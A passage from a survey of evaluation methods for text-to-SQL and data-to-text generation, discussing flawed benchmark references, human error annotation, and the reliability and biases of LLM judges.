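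If several students share the highest grade, a query for the top student may return all of them or just one, and the question rarely says which the user wants. Pourreza and Rafiei found that 22.6% of the reference queries in Spider's development set could return different rows because of ties or loose grouping. They rewrote 206 references to return every tied row or group the data properly, then scored the full set against the originals. Execution accuracy was 92.3%, so a system that always followed these sensible rules would lose almost eight points.

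For seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, a query passes only if it deletes quotation marks from the data. The questions do not mention this step, and even an SQL expert could not infer it from them.

One BIRD question has both an incorrect reference query and ambiguous wording. It asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time on the third lap. The reference query wrongly sorts lap times as text. The question doesn't specify which of the many French Grands Prix it means, or whether to return the driver's name or identification number. Jin and colleagues corrected the query, then rewrote the question to cover every year and to request the number. The new version can be scored fairly, but it no longer tests how a system handles the vague requests that people often make. Pourreza and Rafiei suggest keeping such questions and adding a reference for each valid reading, much as WebNLG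 has several texts for one set of triples.

### Corrections to the benchmarks

BIRD's organisers have repaired some of the references. Kim and colleagues used a June 2024 version of the development set that already included modified references, which is why their scores differ from those in earlier papers. Jin and colleagues audited the first version of Mini-Dev and released two repaired versions. One corrects only the queries, while the other also resolves ambiguities in the questions and notes. Scores on BIRD are therefore comparable only if they were computed on the same version.

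The Spider 2.0 team rewrote questions in July 2025 to make them clearer, including 71 of the 121 with public reference queries. According to Jin and colleagues, this reduced the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors in six questions. One rewritten question defines the percentage of motorcyclist deaths as deaths divided by collisions, which could exceed 100%. The team updated its reference queries on 29 October 2025, but the audit used the queries as they stood in August, so its 62.8% does not describe the current references. *FlexSQL* (May 2026) lists 544 questions in the benchmark, three fewer than Jin and colleagues counted.

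Liu and colleagues were still finding defective references in the original Spider in September 2026, and a month later *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings with Small LLMs via Iterative Retry Workflows* (2026) still reported scores on Spider's 1,034 development questions. Outsiders can correct only the reference answers that the organisers publish. BIRD's test set is hidden, and 426 of the 547 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow had no public reference query when Jin and colleagues did their audit.

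## Marking errors directly against the data

Span annotation avoids the problem of faulty references because it doesn't use any. An annotator checks a generated text against its data, marks each stretch of words (a span) that is wrong, and labels its error type, such as "wrong number". From the resulting list of errors and their positions, a developer can see how many there are and what to repair.

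### Fact-checking basketball reports

Later studies adapted the protocol in Thomson and Reiter (2020), *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. The researchers wanted careful human marking as a standard for testing cheaper methods. They used 21 match reports, averaging 289 words, that three neural systems had generated from basketball statistics. Three annotators marked every report, and the researchers merged the marks by majority. The examples in the table come from a report the researchers assembled to illustrate the error types.

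| Type of error | Example | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The report gives a team two defeats, but it had none | 184 |
| Name | "Monday" for a game played on Wednesday | 105 |
| Word | "Out-scored" for the team that scored less | 80 |
| Context | A Suns player "added 15 points" straight after a sentence about the Grizzlies' leading scorer | 19 |
| Not checkable | A player's average for the season so far | 6 |
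| Other | | 3 |
| No majority for one type | | 21 |

In the context error, the player did score 15 points. The sentence misleads only because its position implies that he played for the Grizzlies.

Thomson and Reiter count a statement as an error if it is false in the real world. The systems had no data about future games, so a sentence about a team's next opponent was a guess, but annotators left it unmarked if the guess was right. Most later studies instead mark anything the input does not support, even if it is true.

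Many errors can also be marked in more than one way. If a report credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and 6 rebounds, an annotator could mark either the name or both numbers as wrong. Annotators had to choose the reading that needed the fewest corrections, which is not always easy to find. In one sentence from a later set of reports, two annotators marked seven errors and the third marked nine, because they disagreed about which player the sentence described.

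Fleiss's kappa for the type of error was 0.79, but all three annotators gave the same type to only 237 of the 418 errors, usually because one of them had not marked the error. Each annotator needed 20 to 30 minutes per report, and annotating a report cost about 30 dollars. Four of the 18 crowdworkers who tried the screening task passed.

Thomson and Reiter used the marked errors to test an existing accuracy score, which extracts facts from a text and looks them up in the data. It detected 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and it cannot detect the other types. Published systems had scored above 90% on it, yet the three systems in this study averaged 15 to 21 errors per report.

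A year later, in *Generation Challenges*, Thomson and Reiter (2021) reported a competition to find the errors more cheaply. The 30 test reports contained 622 errors. The best automatic entry found 69% of them, and 76% of its marks were right. No automatic entry found any context errors, and all of them missed the same 84 errors, including a claim that one team was "out-scoring" another 28-28. One person who worked from automatic highlights did better, finding 84% of the errors with 88% of the marks right. Consulting human-written match reports as well as the data did not guarantee success, since the only entry that did so found 52% of the errors.

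### Fresh data for language models

Published test sets may end up in a language model's training data. To avoid this, Kasner and Dušek built Quintd, a tool that downloads new data from public sources (*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, 2024). Between November 2023 and January 2024, they collected 100 test inputs for each of five tasks: weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey summaries, captions for health charts, and descriptions of Wikidata entities. Nobody had written reference texts for these inputs, so a model could not have memorised any.

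They reduced the error types to four and illustrated them with a data sheet for a Nokia phone that comes in black, blue and grey and has a display of 320 by 240 pixels. A text that gives the display as 320 by 320 is incorrect. A statement that the phone is produced in Finland is not checkable, because the sheet does not mention a country. Saying the phone is available in black is misleading, because it suggests there are no other colours. The fourth type, "other", covers bad grammar or style, irrelevance and repetition.

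A hundred crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs of three open 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did the same task with similar instructions.

| Model | Texts with an error, people | Texts with an error, GPT-4 | Errors per text, people | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 86% | 94% | 3.2 | 84 |
| Mistral | 81% | 93% | 3.9 | 115 |
| Zephyr | 76% | 89% | 2.6 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 76% | 1.4 | 85 |

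On average, people found at least one error in 81% of the open models' texts, and GPT-4 did so in 92%. People marked a statement that contradicted the data in 47% to 54% of each open model's texts, but a fault of the "other" type in only 8% to 14%. A reader who judged only the language would have found little wrong with these texts.

The kind of error depended on the task. For Wikidata, whose inputs are short lists of facts, the models rarely contradicted the data but added about one unsupported statement per text. For weather forecasts, the models had to condense a long series of measurements, and they averaged more than eight errors per forecast.

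The number of errors per text also depends on length, since longer texts have more chances for mistakes. Mistral made the most errors per text, but Llama 2 made more per 100 tokens (3.8, compared with Mistral's 3.4).

### The same tasks with newer models

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, August 2026) repeated the test with larger and newer models, using GPT-5.1 as the main judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second one. The table gives the share of texts with at least one marked error. GPT-4.1 and the first version of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, worked from a prompt alone. The researchers had fine-tuned the other version on WebNLG.

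| Task | GPT-4.1 (GPT-5.1 as judge) | Qwen3-32B (GPT-5.1) | Qwen3-32B (Gemini) | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B (GPT-5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata entities | 11% | 33% | 40% | 8% |
| Ice hockey | 26% | 47% | 33% | 2% |
| Weather | 49% | 92% | 97% | 69% |
| Phones | 57% | 34% | 10% | 36% |
| Health charts | 38% | 61% | 79% | 22% |
| Average | 36% | 53% | 52% | 27% |

Accuracy has clearly improved since GPT-3.5, although the change of judge may explain part of the difference. Errors remained common in forecasts, where even GPT-4.1 made an error in about half of its texts. All the models in the table date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may make fewer errors.

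GPT-4.1 did worst on phones, where 57% of its descriptions contained something that GPT-5.1 could not find in the data, though only 1% contradicted the data. Song and colleagues suggest that training gives language models a good deal of information about phones, so some of these additions may be true. Thomson and Reiter's real-world standard would not count the true ones as errors, but they are still errors for someone who needs a text that states only what is in the data.

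The choice of judge also mattered more than the averages show. The two judges' averages for the prompted Qwen3-32B were almost the same, but GPT-5.1 found errors in 34% of its phone descriptions and Gemini found errors in 10%.

To check GPT-5.1 against people, three researchers from the project marked errors in 240 texts, which four systems had written for the same 60 inputs. For each task, the researchers compared the average number of errors that people found for each system with the average number that GPT-5.1 found. Pearson's correlation was between 0.90 and 0.94 for phones, charts and weather, 0.83 for Wikidata and 0.73 for ice hockey.

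These correlations are based on only four systems, and one of them could be an outlier. On ice hockey, people found 4.5 errors per text from the worst system and no more than 1.5 from any other. The researchers also chose the inputs partly by the types of error GPT-5.1 had marked, which may have left out cases where it tends to miss errors. The check supports using GPT-5.1 to separate clearly better systems from worse ones, but it provides little evidence about how well GPT-5.1 separates systems of similar quality.

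### Texts that leave things out

Annotators can mark only words that are in the text, so they cannot mark omissions. Song and colleagues also instructed their judges in their prompt not to count omissions as errors. A system can therefore lower its error count by writing less.

One of the ice hockey inputs describes a match between Sibir Novosibirsk and Severstal Cherepovets. Severstal scored in the first period, Sibir equalised in the second, and Severstal scored the winning goal in the third. A text consisting only of "Severstal played Sibir" would have no errors, although it leaves out the result.

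Song and colleagues found a real example of this when they compared three datasets for fine-tuning Qwen3-32B: WebNLG, E2E (restaurant descriptions) and KELM-Q1. GPT-5.1 counted the errors and separately rated content coverage from 1 to 5. The table omits KELM-Q1, which did worse than WebNLG on both measures for every task.

| Fine-tuned on | Ice hockey, errors per text | Ice hockey, coverage | Phones, errors per text | Phones, coverage |
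|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 0.02 | 3.99 | 0.65 | 3.23 |
| E2E | 0.00 | 2.56 | 0.39 | 2.43 |

By error counts alone, E2E would be a better choice than WebNLG for both tasks. Its ice hockey summaries had no errors, but they left out much more of the match.

To rate coverage, a judge sees the data and the text and estimates how much of the important content the text includes. A 5 means at least 90%, and a 3 means between 40% and 70%. Every fact counts as important for Wikidata, but for the other tasks the judge decides what matters, because readers don't want a forecast that lists every measurement.

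The researchers needed this check for their main result, that training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on texts written by a larger one greatly reduced its errors. The reduction would mean little if the model had simply written less, but GPT-5.1's ratings mostly rule this out. Coverage rose from 3.20 to 3.85 on phones and from 3.82 to 3.97 on ice hockey. On weather, it fell from 2.78 to 2.57 while errors fell from 6.1 to 2.0 per text, so omissions may explain a little of that improvement.

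The coverage ratings are uncertain. Krippendorff's alpha between the two judges was 0.73 across all tasks, but only 0.37 within weather and 0.28 within ice hockey. The overall figure is higher largely because both judges rated coverage much higher on some tasks than on others. Song and colleagues report no human ratings of coverage.

Omissions are easier to define when a text should state every input fact, as in WebNLG. In that setting, the two-way check in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* can detect omissions.

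### Agreement on the exact words

Two annotators can agree that a text contains an error but disagree about which words are wrong or what type of error it is. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, measure these disagreements separately with two versions of F1. If A and B are the two annotators' sets of marks, then

precision = the average, over the marks in A, of the share of characters that B also marked

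recall = the average, over the marks in B, of the share of characters that A also marked

Soft F1 ignores the type of error. Hard F1 counts an overlap only if both annotators chose the same type.

In the Nokia text, suppose both annotators mark the display size as incorrect. The first marks "black" as misleading, while the second marks "black color" as incorrect. The second annotator's marks cover everything the first marked, so soft precision is 1. The first covers the whole display size but only 5 of the 11 characters in "black color", so soft recall is 0.73 and soft F1 is 0.84. Hard F1 is only 0.50 because the annotators gave the colour different error types.

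Agreement in practice is much lower than this. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short promotional sentences that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions. The input is prose instead of structured data, but the annotators' task is the same. Two crowdworkers marked each of 496 sentences, in separate rounds for longer and shorter descriptions. The ranges in the table come from comparing a model with each of the two sets of human marks.

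| Descriptions | Compared annotators | Soft F1 (overlap only) | Hard F1 (overlap and type) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Two people | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Longer | A person and GPT-4o | 0.19–0.26 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Longer | A person and Gemma 3 | 0.16 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Shorter | Two people | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Shorter | A person and GPT-4o | 0.27–0.29 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Shorter | A person and Gemma 3 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.07–0.10 |

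People agreed on only about a third of what they marked, even when the type of error didn't matter. On shorter descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so Schmidtová and colleagues' conclusion that no language model reached the human level of agreement holds only for longer descriptions.

This is a low standard, because many of the human marks were wrong. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks. One check described a hotel in Dubai as having a view across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Experts reviewed a sample of the human marks and found that slightly over half pointed to no real error. Crowdworkers seem to have marked a statement as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description.

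GPT-4o marked too many errors, with 258 marks on the sentences from longer descriptions and 298 on those from shorter ones, where each set of human annotators made between 144 and 176. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, had the opposite fault and made very few marks, though they were accurate. An error rate therefore depends heavily on who or what did the marking, even if the ranking of the systems stays the same.

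Kasner and colleagues found a similar pattern on structured data. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test marked errors in 1,200 texts about weather, phones and football. o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 mostly agreed with the crowdworkers at least as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Marking a thousand texts cost about 500 dollars with crowdworkers and 3.60 dollars with o3-mini.

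The researchers then judged samples of the marks and accepted 45% of 108 human marks and about 50% of 216 model marks as fully correct. Half of the 216 model marks came from a harder task, detecting propaganda. Some of the models' mistakes were pedantic, such as marking a rounded number as misleading, while others were misreadings, such as claiming that the data contained no wind speeds.

Model marks accepted by the researchers had only a 51% overlap with the crowdworkers' marks, or 24% if the error types also had to match. So the models found many real errors that the crowdworkers had missed or classified differently. When agreement is this low, a mismatch with one person's marks is weak evidence that a model is wrong.

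Song and colleagues' results show that agreement improves when researchers add up the marks. The table uses alpha for their three human annotators and Pearson's correlation for their two LLM judges, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Annotators | Single tokens | Errors per text | Average errors per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people (alpha) | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini (Pearson) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

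Adding up errors does not improve agreement on every type. For "misleading", alpha among the three human annotators was close to zero at all three levels. The LLM judges also disagreed about types. On the same 48 forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 7 spans as misleading and 20 as not checkable, while Gemini marked 57 as misleading and 1 as not checkable. The total number of errors is therefore a safer basis for comparing systems than the number of errors of any one disputed type.

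### Missing comparisons with BLEU

Span annotation has exposed many errors in fluent texts but has produced little direct evidence about BLEU. The Quintd inputs have no reference texts, so nobody can compute a normal BLEU score for the outputs. Kasner and Dušek also left out older data-to-text systems because most need reference texts for training. The high error rates show that fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, but not whether BLEU would have ranked the same models differently.

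The basketball reports have human-written counterparts, but Thomson and Reiter used their error marks to test the fact-extraction score instead of BLEU. The closest comparisons between BLEU and human error counts are the two studies of rule-based generators written by language models, but each covered only three systems and neither marked the exact words that were wrong.

Schmidtová and colleagues did compute BLEU for the hotel sentences, but they compared each sentence with the hotel's description rather than with a reference. On a separate set of 120 sentences, they correlated the scores with the share of people who thought a sentence contained an error. The strength of the Spearman correlation was 0.51 for BLEU and 0.63 for the share of a sentence's words that also occur in the description. A sentence that copies its words from a description is likely to be accurate, which helps both scores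 here but would not help them on a table of temperatures.

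## Language models as judges of both tasks

An LLM judge can also rate a whole text, or accept or reject a whole query, without marking specific errors. Such judges could help most with correct outputs that differ from the reference, where BLEU and F1 fail. To trust them, a developer needs evidence that their verdicts on such outputs match people's.

### Human instructions as prompts

Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Ask Me Like I’m Human*, gave language models the exact written instructions that human raters had followed. One of their tasks used the English texts from the 2020 WebNLG competition, which people had rated from 0 to 100 on five qualities. Mistral (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Command R+ (104 billion) rated the same texts. The table gives Pearson correlations between each model's ratings and the average human ratings.

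| Quality | One person | Mistral | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Data coverage | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Relevance | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Fluency | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Text structure | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Huidrom and Belz conclude that anyone choosing between a few human judges and a language model should use the model. But the comparison seems biased towards the models. The models' correlations are calculated over 17 averages, one for each of 16 systems and one for the human-written texts, while the figures for a single human judge appear to describe ratings of individual texts, which are much noisier.

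Averaging ratings over many texts cancels out most of the random errors, which raises correlations without improving the judgement of any single text. If a person's rating of a text is the system's true quality plus a random error, and the two have equal variance, a single rating correlates with the system's quality at 0.71. When the same person rates 178 texts from each system, the average ratings correlate with quality at more than 0.99. LLM judges benefit from averaging in the same way. In the GEM evaluation, their correlations with people were about twice as high for whole systems as for single texts.

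Four weak systems also account for much of the agreement. Recomputing the three-model correlations from the published averages without those four lowers them from 0.97 to 0.59 for correctness and from 0.78 to 0.40 for fluency.

The results for fluency are weaker because the models gave similar scores to programs that people rated differently. People gave the University of Montréal's template program an average of 77.8 for fluency and Amazon's entry 90.3, a difference of 12.5 points. The three models gave them 94.9 and 95.6, a difference of 0.7. Greater disagreement among people about fluency can't explain the weaker results, because one person's correlation with the average was almost identical for all five WebNLG qualities. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in LLM judges, did find higher correlations with people on qualities about which people agreed more.

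As in the GEM evaluation, the models gave higher scores than people did. Given the same instructions as the human raters, they averaged 90.8 for fluency, compared with 83.3 from people, and 98.0 for relevance, compared with 91.5.

Huidrom and Belz also tried shorter prompts. Mistral's correlation for text structure fell from 0.49 to 0.16 under a short prompt that defined the qualities, but rose to 0.79 under one without the definitions. Llama 3's correlation for correctness, by contrast, was 0.93 with the definitions and 0.25 without them. In their results for the three models combined, both short prompts did slightly better than the human instructions on fluency and text structure, although Huidrom and Belz report that the human instructions worked better in every scenario.

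### Human panels that disagree

The other task in the study used summaries of basketball games from five sources, including human writers. Raters compared pairs of summaries for coherence, grammar and repetition. Two research groups had already repeated an earlier human evaluation of these summaries. One group's panel ranked a template program first for coherence, and the other group's panel ranked it last. The correlation between the two panels was −0.59.

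Huidrom and Belz took a majority vote of three language models, which correlated at 0.99 with the second panel and −0.63 with the first. They interpret this as a sign that the second panel was more reliable, and suggest using LLM judges as a sanity check when human evaluations conflict. With only five sources, the template program strongly influences these figures. The models and the second panel may also have shared a bias against templates, in which case their agreement would not show that either was right.

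A language model judge's correlation with human judgement can depend on which humans took part. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The scores from one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' ratings. Random error among the crowdworkers doesn't explain this difference, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others.

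The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, so they were consistent but useless for ranking systems. Increasing the judge model's size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised its correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with crowdworkers near zero. The experts had an advantage in consistency because they saw one another's scores before their second round of rating.

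### What a judge of SQL sees

A language model judging a database query can receive any of the question, the schema (a description of the tables and columns), the generated query, the reference query, and the results of both queries. What its verdict means depends on which of these it receives.

A judge that must follow the reference answer will repeat any mistakes in it. The judge prompt in *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026), for example, contains the question, the system's response and the reference answer, with instructions not to attempt the problem or argue for any other answer.

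*AgentNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge even less information: the two result tables, each cut to 500 characters, without the question or the queries. The judge classifies a result that contains the reference answer plus other values as a partial match, which counts as correct. If the right answer is 71, a query that returns 71 and 72 passes. An extra column of names may be harmless, but an extra customer in a list of people who owe money is an error, and the judge can't tell whether the extra values matter without seeing the question.

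Other judges compare the queries themselves. In *Taming SQL Complexity*, Zeng, Ma and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) developed a prompt that contains both queries and can include the schema, the results and worked examples. They tested it on query pairs from a business platform. GPT-4 was right 95% of the time when it labelled two queries equivalent, but 36% of the pairs it labelled different were in fact equivalent.

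For a separate set of artificial query pairs, Zeng and colleagues then used a program to rewrite nested queries as joins and prompted the model to imagine running both queries on a small database. With these changes, the judge correctly identified 95% of equivalent pairs, up from 61%, but 84% of different pairs, down from 90%. Which version is better depends on whether rejecting a good query or accepting a bad one does more harm.

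Even a judge with all the information needs a rule for vague questions. In *FlinkEval*, Gliozzo, Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues (2026) tested queries for continuously arriving data. Their judges saw the question, the schema, the generated and reference queries, and the results of both. One set of 600 questions used everyday business language. For a question such as "Which of my policies are about to expire?", the reference query might select active policies that end within 30 days.

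GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote one query for each question. 27.0% of the queries passed when the judges used the reference to interpret the question, and 74.8% passed when they treated the reference as only one acceptable reading. For fully specified questions, the pass rates under the two rules were almost the same, 79.5% and 79.7%. The outcome still changed for 117 of the 600 queries, but changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out.

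### A production judge that invented faults

In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) examined a judge already in use. Their system generates practice questions and queries for a table of telecom customers. Several language models write queries for each question and compare the results, and a final judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether the query is faithful to the question. The judge's input includes the schema, the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result, but no reference query.

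Analysts had noticed that the judge was rejecting reasonable queries. Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged as faulty. They considered 192 faithful, but the judge had rejected 148 of those. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the researchers was 0.04, barely better than chance. On a random sample of 200 queries, kappa was 0.42, which is a better estimate of the judge's normal performance.

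The researchers attributed 66% of the false alarms to one mistake. One column holds customer grades, including the legitimate codes E and z. When these appeared in the result rows, the judge treated only A to D as valid and rejected the query for including invalid grades, although the question had not asked to exclude any. A second classification found this mistake in only 68% of the cases attributed to it, but GPT-4o-mini itself did the classifying, so this was hardly an independent check.

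Removing the result rows from the prompt raised kappa from 0.04 to 0.37. The judge then rejected 7% of the faithful queries, down from 77%, but it missed 60% of the unfaithful ones, up from 14%. Other prompts had similar effects, and changing the model worked better.

| Judge | Kappa, mostly flagged queries | Kappa, random queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
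| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The left-hand column is biased against GPT-4o-mini because the researchers chose those queries largely from ones it had rejected. The random sample is fairer and still shows a large difference. Qwen is an open model that the team can run itself for about 10 cents per thousand queries, compared with 30 dollars for Opus.

Combining judges helped only when all of them were good. When the three stronger judges had to agree and people decided the rest, the judges settled 90% of the flagged-set queries, with a kappa of 0.79 on those queries. A majority vote on every query reached only 0.73, so much of the gain came from leaving out the hard cases. Adding GPT-4o-mini to the group cut the share of queries settled automatically to 29%.

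The four judges also checked 106 reference queries from BIRD's finance questions, and 65 were flagged by at least one judge. The researchers classified 27 of these as real errors, 16 as ambiguous questions and 22 as false alarms, and an outside annotator confirmed 23 of the errors. One reference query searches for 20 August 1997, but the question is about 2 September 1998. Another returns the youngest person instead of the oldest.

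Qwen caught 85% of the 27 errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the queries. Its true detection rate is probably lower than 85%, because people examined only the flagged queries, so the 27 exclude any errors that all four judges missed. A fuller description of the schema had mixed effects. It reduced GPT-5.4-mini's false alarms on BIRD, where column names are often codes, but lowered Qwen's detection rate to 78%. On Spider, where column names are ordinary English, it raised GPT-4o-mini's false alarms from 11.0% to 15.9%.

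### Agreement of 98%

High agreement with people can describe very different achievements. The table compares SQL judges from 2026.

| Judge and source | Who built the system | What people checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Bogdanov and colleagues | JPMorganChase | All 235 BIRD questions on finance and European football | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Liu, Wu and Fang | The team that uses the judge | 200 random queries from its own pipeline | 98% |
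| Panel of three models, Gliozzo and colleagues | IBM and Confluent | No human check of the lenient verdicts | – |

At JPMorganChase, two team members reviewed the judge's verdicts and marked those they disagreed with. Reviewers who see a verdict first may be more inclined to accept it. The two team members also only compared the generated result with the reference result, which is easy when both are short tables.

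Their 106 finance questions come from the same part of BIRD in which Liu, Wu and Fang found up to 27 faulty references. A judge can agree with people almost perfectly about whether two results match and still reject correct answers when the reference is wrong. Bogdanov and colleagues found correct answers rejected in another part of BIRD, where correcting the references raised their own system's accuracy from 65.6% to 71.9%. The 98% for Qwen is stronger evidence about correctness, because two researchers independently labelled each query by comparing it with the question, but it covers only one table of customer data.

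Some studies rely on a judge without any such check. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports 85.5% accuracy on questions about crime in Chicago. Only 73.5% of the responses matched the reference results, and an LLM judge accepted another 12% as equivalent. According to the paper, nobody audited those acceptances, which came from 106 distinct pairs of queries.

The judge's decisions also changed a ranking in that study. For one agent, a prompt with an example matched the references more often than a prompt with only rules (79.0% against 77.3%). After the judge's additions, the prompt with only rules scored higher (93.1% against 91.9%). Either order could be right, and checking 106 pairs by hand would have taken little time.

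### Bias towards related models

An LLM judge may favour text generated by the same model or a related one. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, found this bias in an earlier kind of score, based on the probability a model assigns to a text. Scores from BART, T5 and GPT models tended to favour summaries by the same model, especially when they compared a summary with the source article instead of a reference. This is a concern for data-to-text generation, where one of the main attractions of LLM judges is that they can work without references.

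A model may prefer its own text because the text really is better, not because the model is biased, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes attempts to separate the two explanations, for example with tasks whose answers a program can verify. It also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave similarly to them, so a judge from another company is not necessarily neutral. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels naming a text's author can also bias verdicts, a problem with a simple remedy: hiding the names.

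These overlaps are common in both tasks. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to count errors in texts by GPT-4.1, although they also used Gemini as a second judge. In *AgentNLQ*, GPT-4o helps run the system and judges its results.

*FlinkEval* used a panel of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to judge five models. Claude Opus 5 passed on 79.6% of questions, GPT-6 Astra on 79.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol on 70.0%, Gemini 3.6 Flash on 65.0% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 35.0%. Two of these models were also judges, and a third came from the same family as a judge. Gemini's fourth place suggests that being a judge did not guarantee a high score, but it doesn't rule out a bias of a few points, since nobody knows what Gemini would have scored with independent judges.

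### Changes of prompt and model

Small changes to a judge's prompt can affect scores as much as the choice of model being judged. In *FlinkEval*, judges passed 87% to 88% of GPT-6 Astra's queries for fully specified questions under an earlier wording of the lenient instructions, and 78% to 80% of the same queries under the revised wording. The revision added information about which queries had run successfully and narrowed the use of "maybe". This drop of about eight points is close to the nine-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a related set of questions, so scores from different prompt versions are not comparable.

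A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) lists inconsistent verdicts between calls as a main difficulty, and gives less weight to verdicts in which the judge reports low confidence. Zeng and colleagues ran their judge three times and added runs when the answers differed. Repetition reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as rejecting grade E.

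Liu, Wu and Fang note that a judge's behaviour may also change without notice, because some providers offer no dated version of a model. They now repeat their check against human labels whenever the model or the schema changes. A developer who can download a model's weights can keep the judge fixed, but an old judge may become less suitable as the systems it evaluates improve.

### Judging systems that were not in the validation

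The case for LLM judges is partly circular. Researchers use them because reference-based scores work poorly on strong systems, but they often validate the judges on the outputs of weaker ones. Agreement between a judge and people on texts from 2020 may not extend to texts from a much better model, and the judge's own high scores for that model can't confirm that it does.

A judge can become less useful without changing. Suppose, for example, that it catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs.

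| In 1,000 outputs | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 200 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 195 of 250 (78%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Correct outputs flagged | about 38 | 47 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 16% | 66% |

On the newer system, the judge misses most of the errors, and most of its flags are wrong. A developer who relied on the validation with the older system would not expect either result. The judge might also misinterpret the same inputs as the newer system, especially if the two are related, and it would then catch an even smaller share of subtle errors.

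The extrapolation will sometimes be sound, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A judge can compare a short text with five triples one by one, even if it could not have written the text as well. The telecom audit offers some support for this, because Qwen agreed closely with people on the random sample even though the queries had already passed a comparison between several models and about 91% of them were faithful by the researchers' estimate. But GPT-4o-mini did poorly on the same queries, so differences between judges do matter when outputs are high-quality.

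The direct solution is to collect new human labels for outputs from the systems the developer now wants to compare, including both outputs the judge accepted and outputs it rejected.

### The alternative annotator test

Even with fresh labels, a developer has to decide how much agreement is enough. *Can LLMs Normalize Databases?* (2026), which tests how well models reorganise tables to remove repeated data, compared its judge with human experts. Using a version of kappa that penalises near misses less, it found agreement of 0.857 between the judge and people, and 0.896 between people. The paper calls the two statistically indistinguishable. Reporting both figures is helpful, but a statistical test can miss a real difference, especially when the sample is small.

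Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that a model must pass to justify using it in place of human annotators. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. It sets one annotator aside and checks whether the model or that person comes closer to the remaining annotators. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it depends on the distance from their ratings.

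Let ρ(model) be the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, and ρ(person) the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d = ρ(person) − ρ(model), n is the number of items, and s is the standard deviation of the differences on single items. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model wins against this annotator if d is significantly below ε.

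For example, the model and an annotator might tie on 70 of 100 texts, with the person closer on 18 and the model closer on 12. Then ρ(person) is 0.88, ρ(model) is 0.82 and d is 0.06. With an allowance of 0.2, t is −2.6 and the model wins, although the person was closer more often. With an allowance of 0.1, t is −0.7 and the model does not win. The result depends heavily on the allowance, which reflects how much accuracy the researcher is willing to trade for lower cost.

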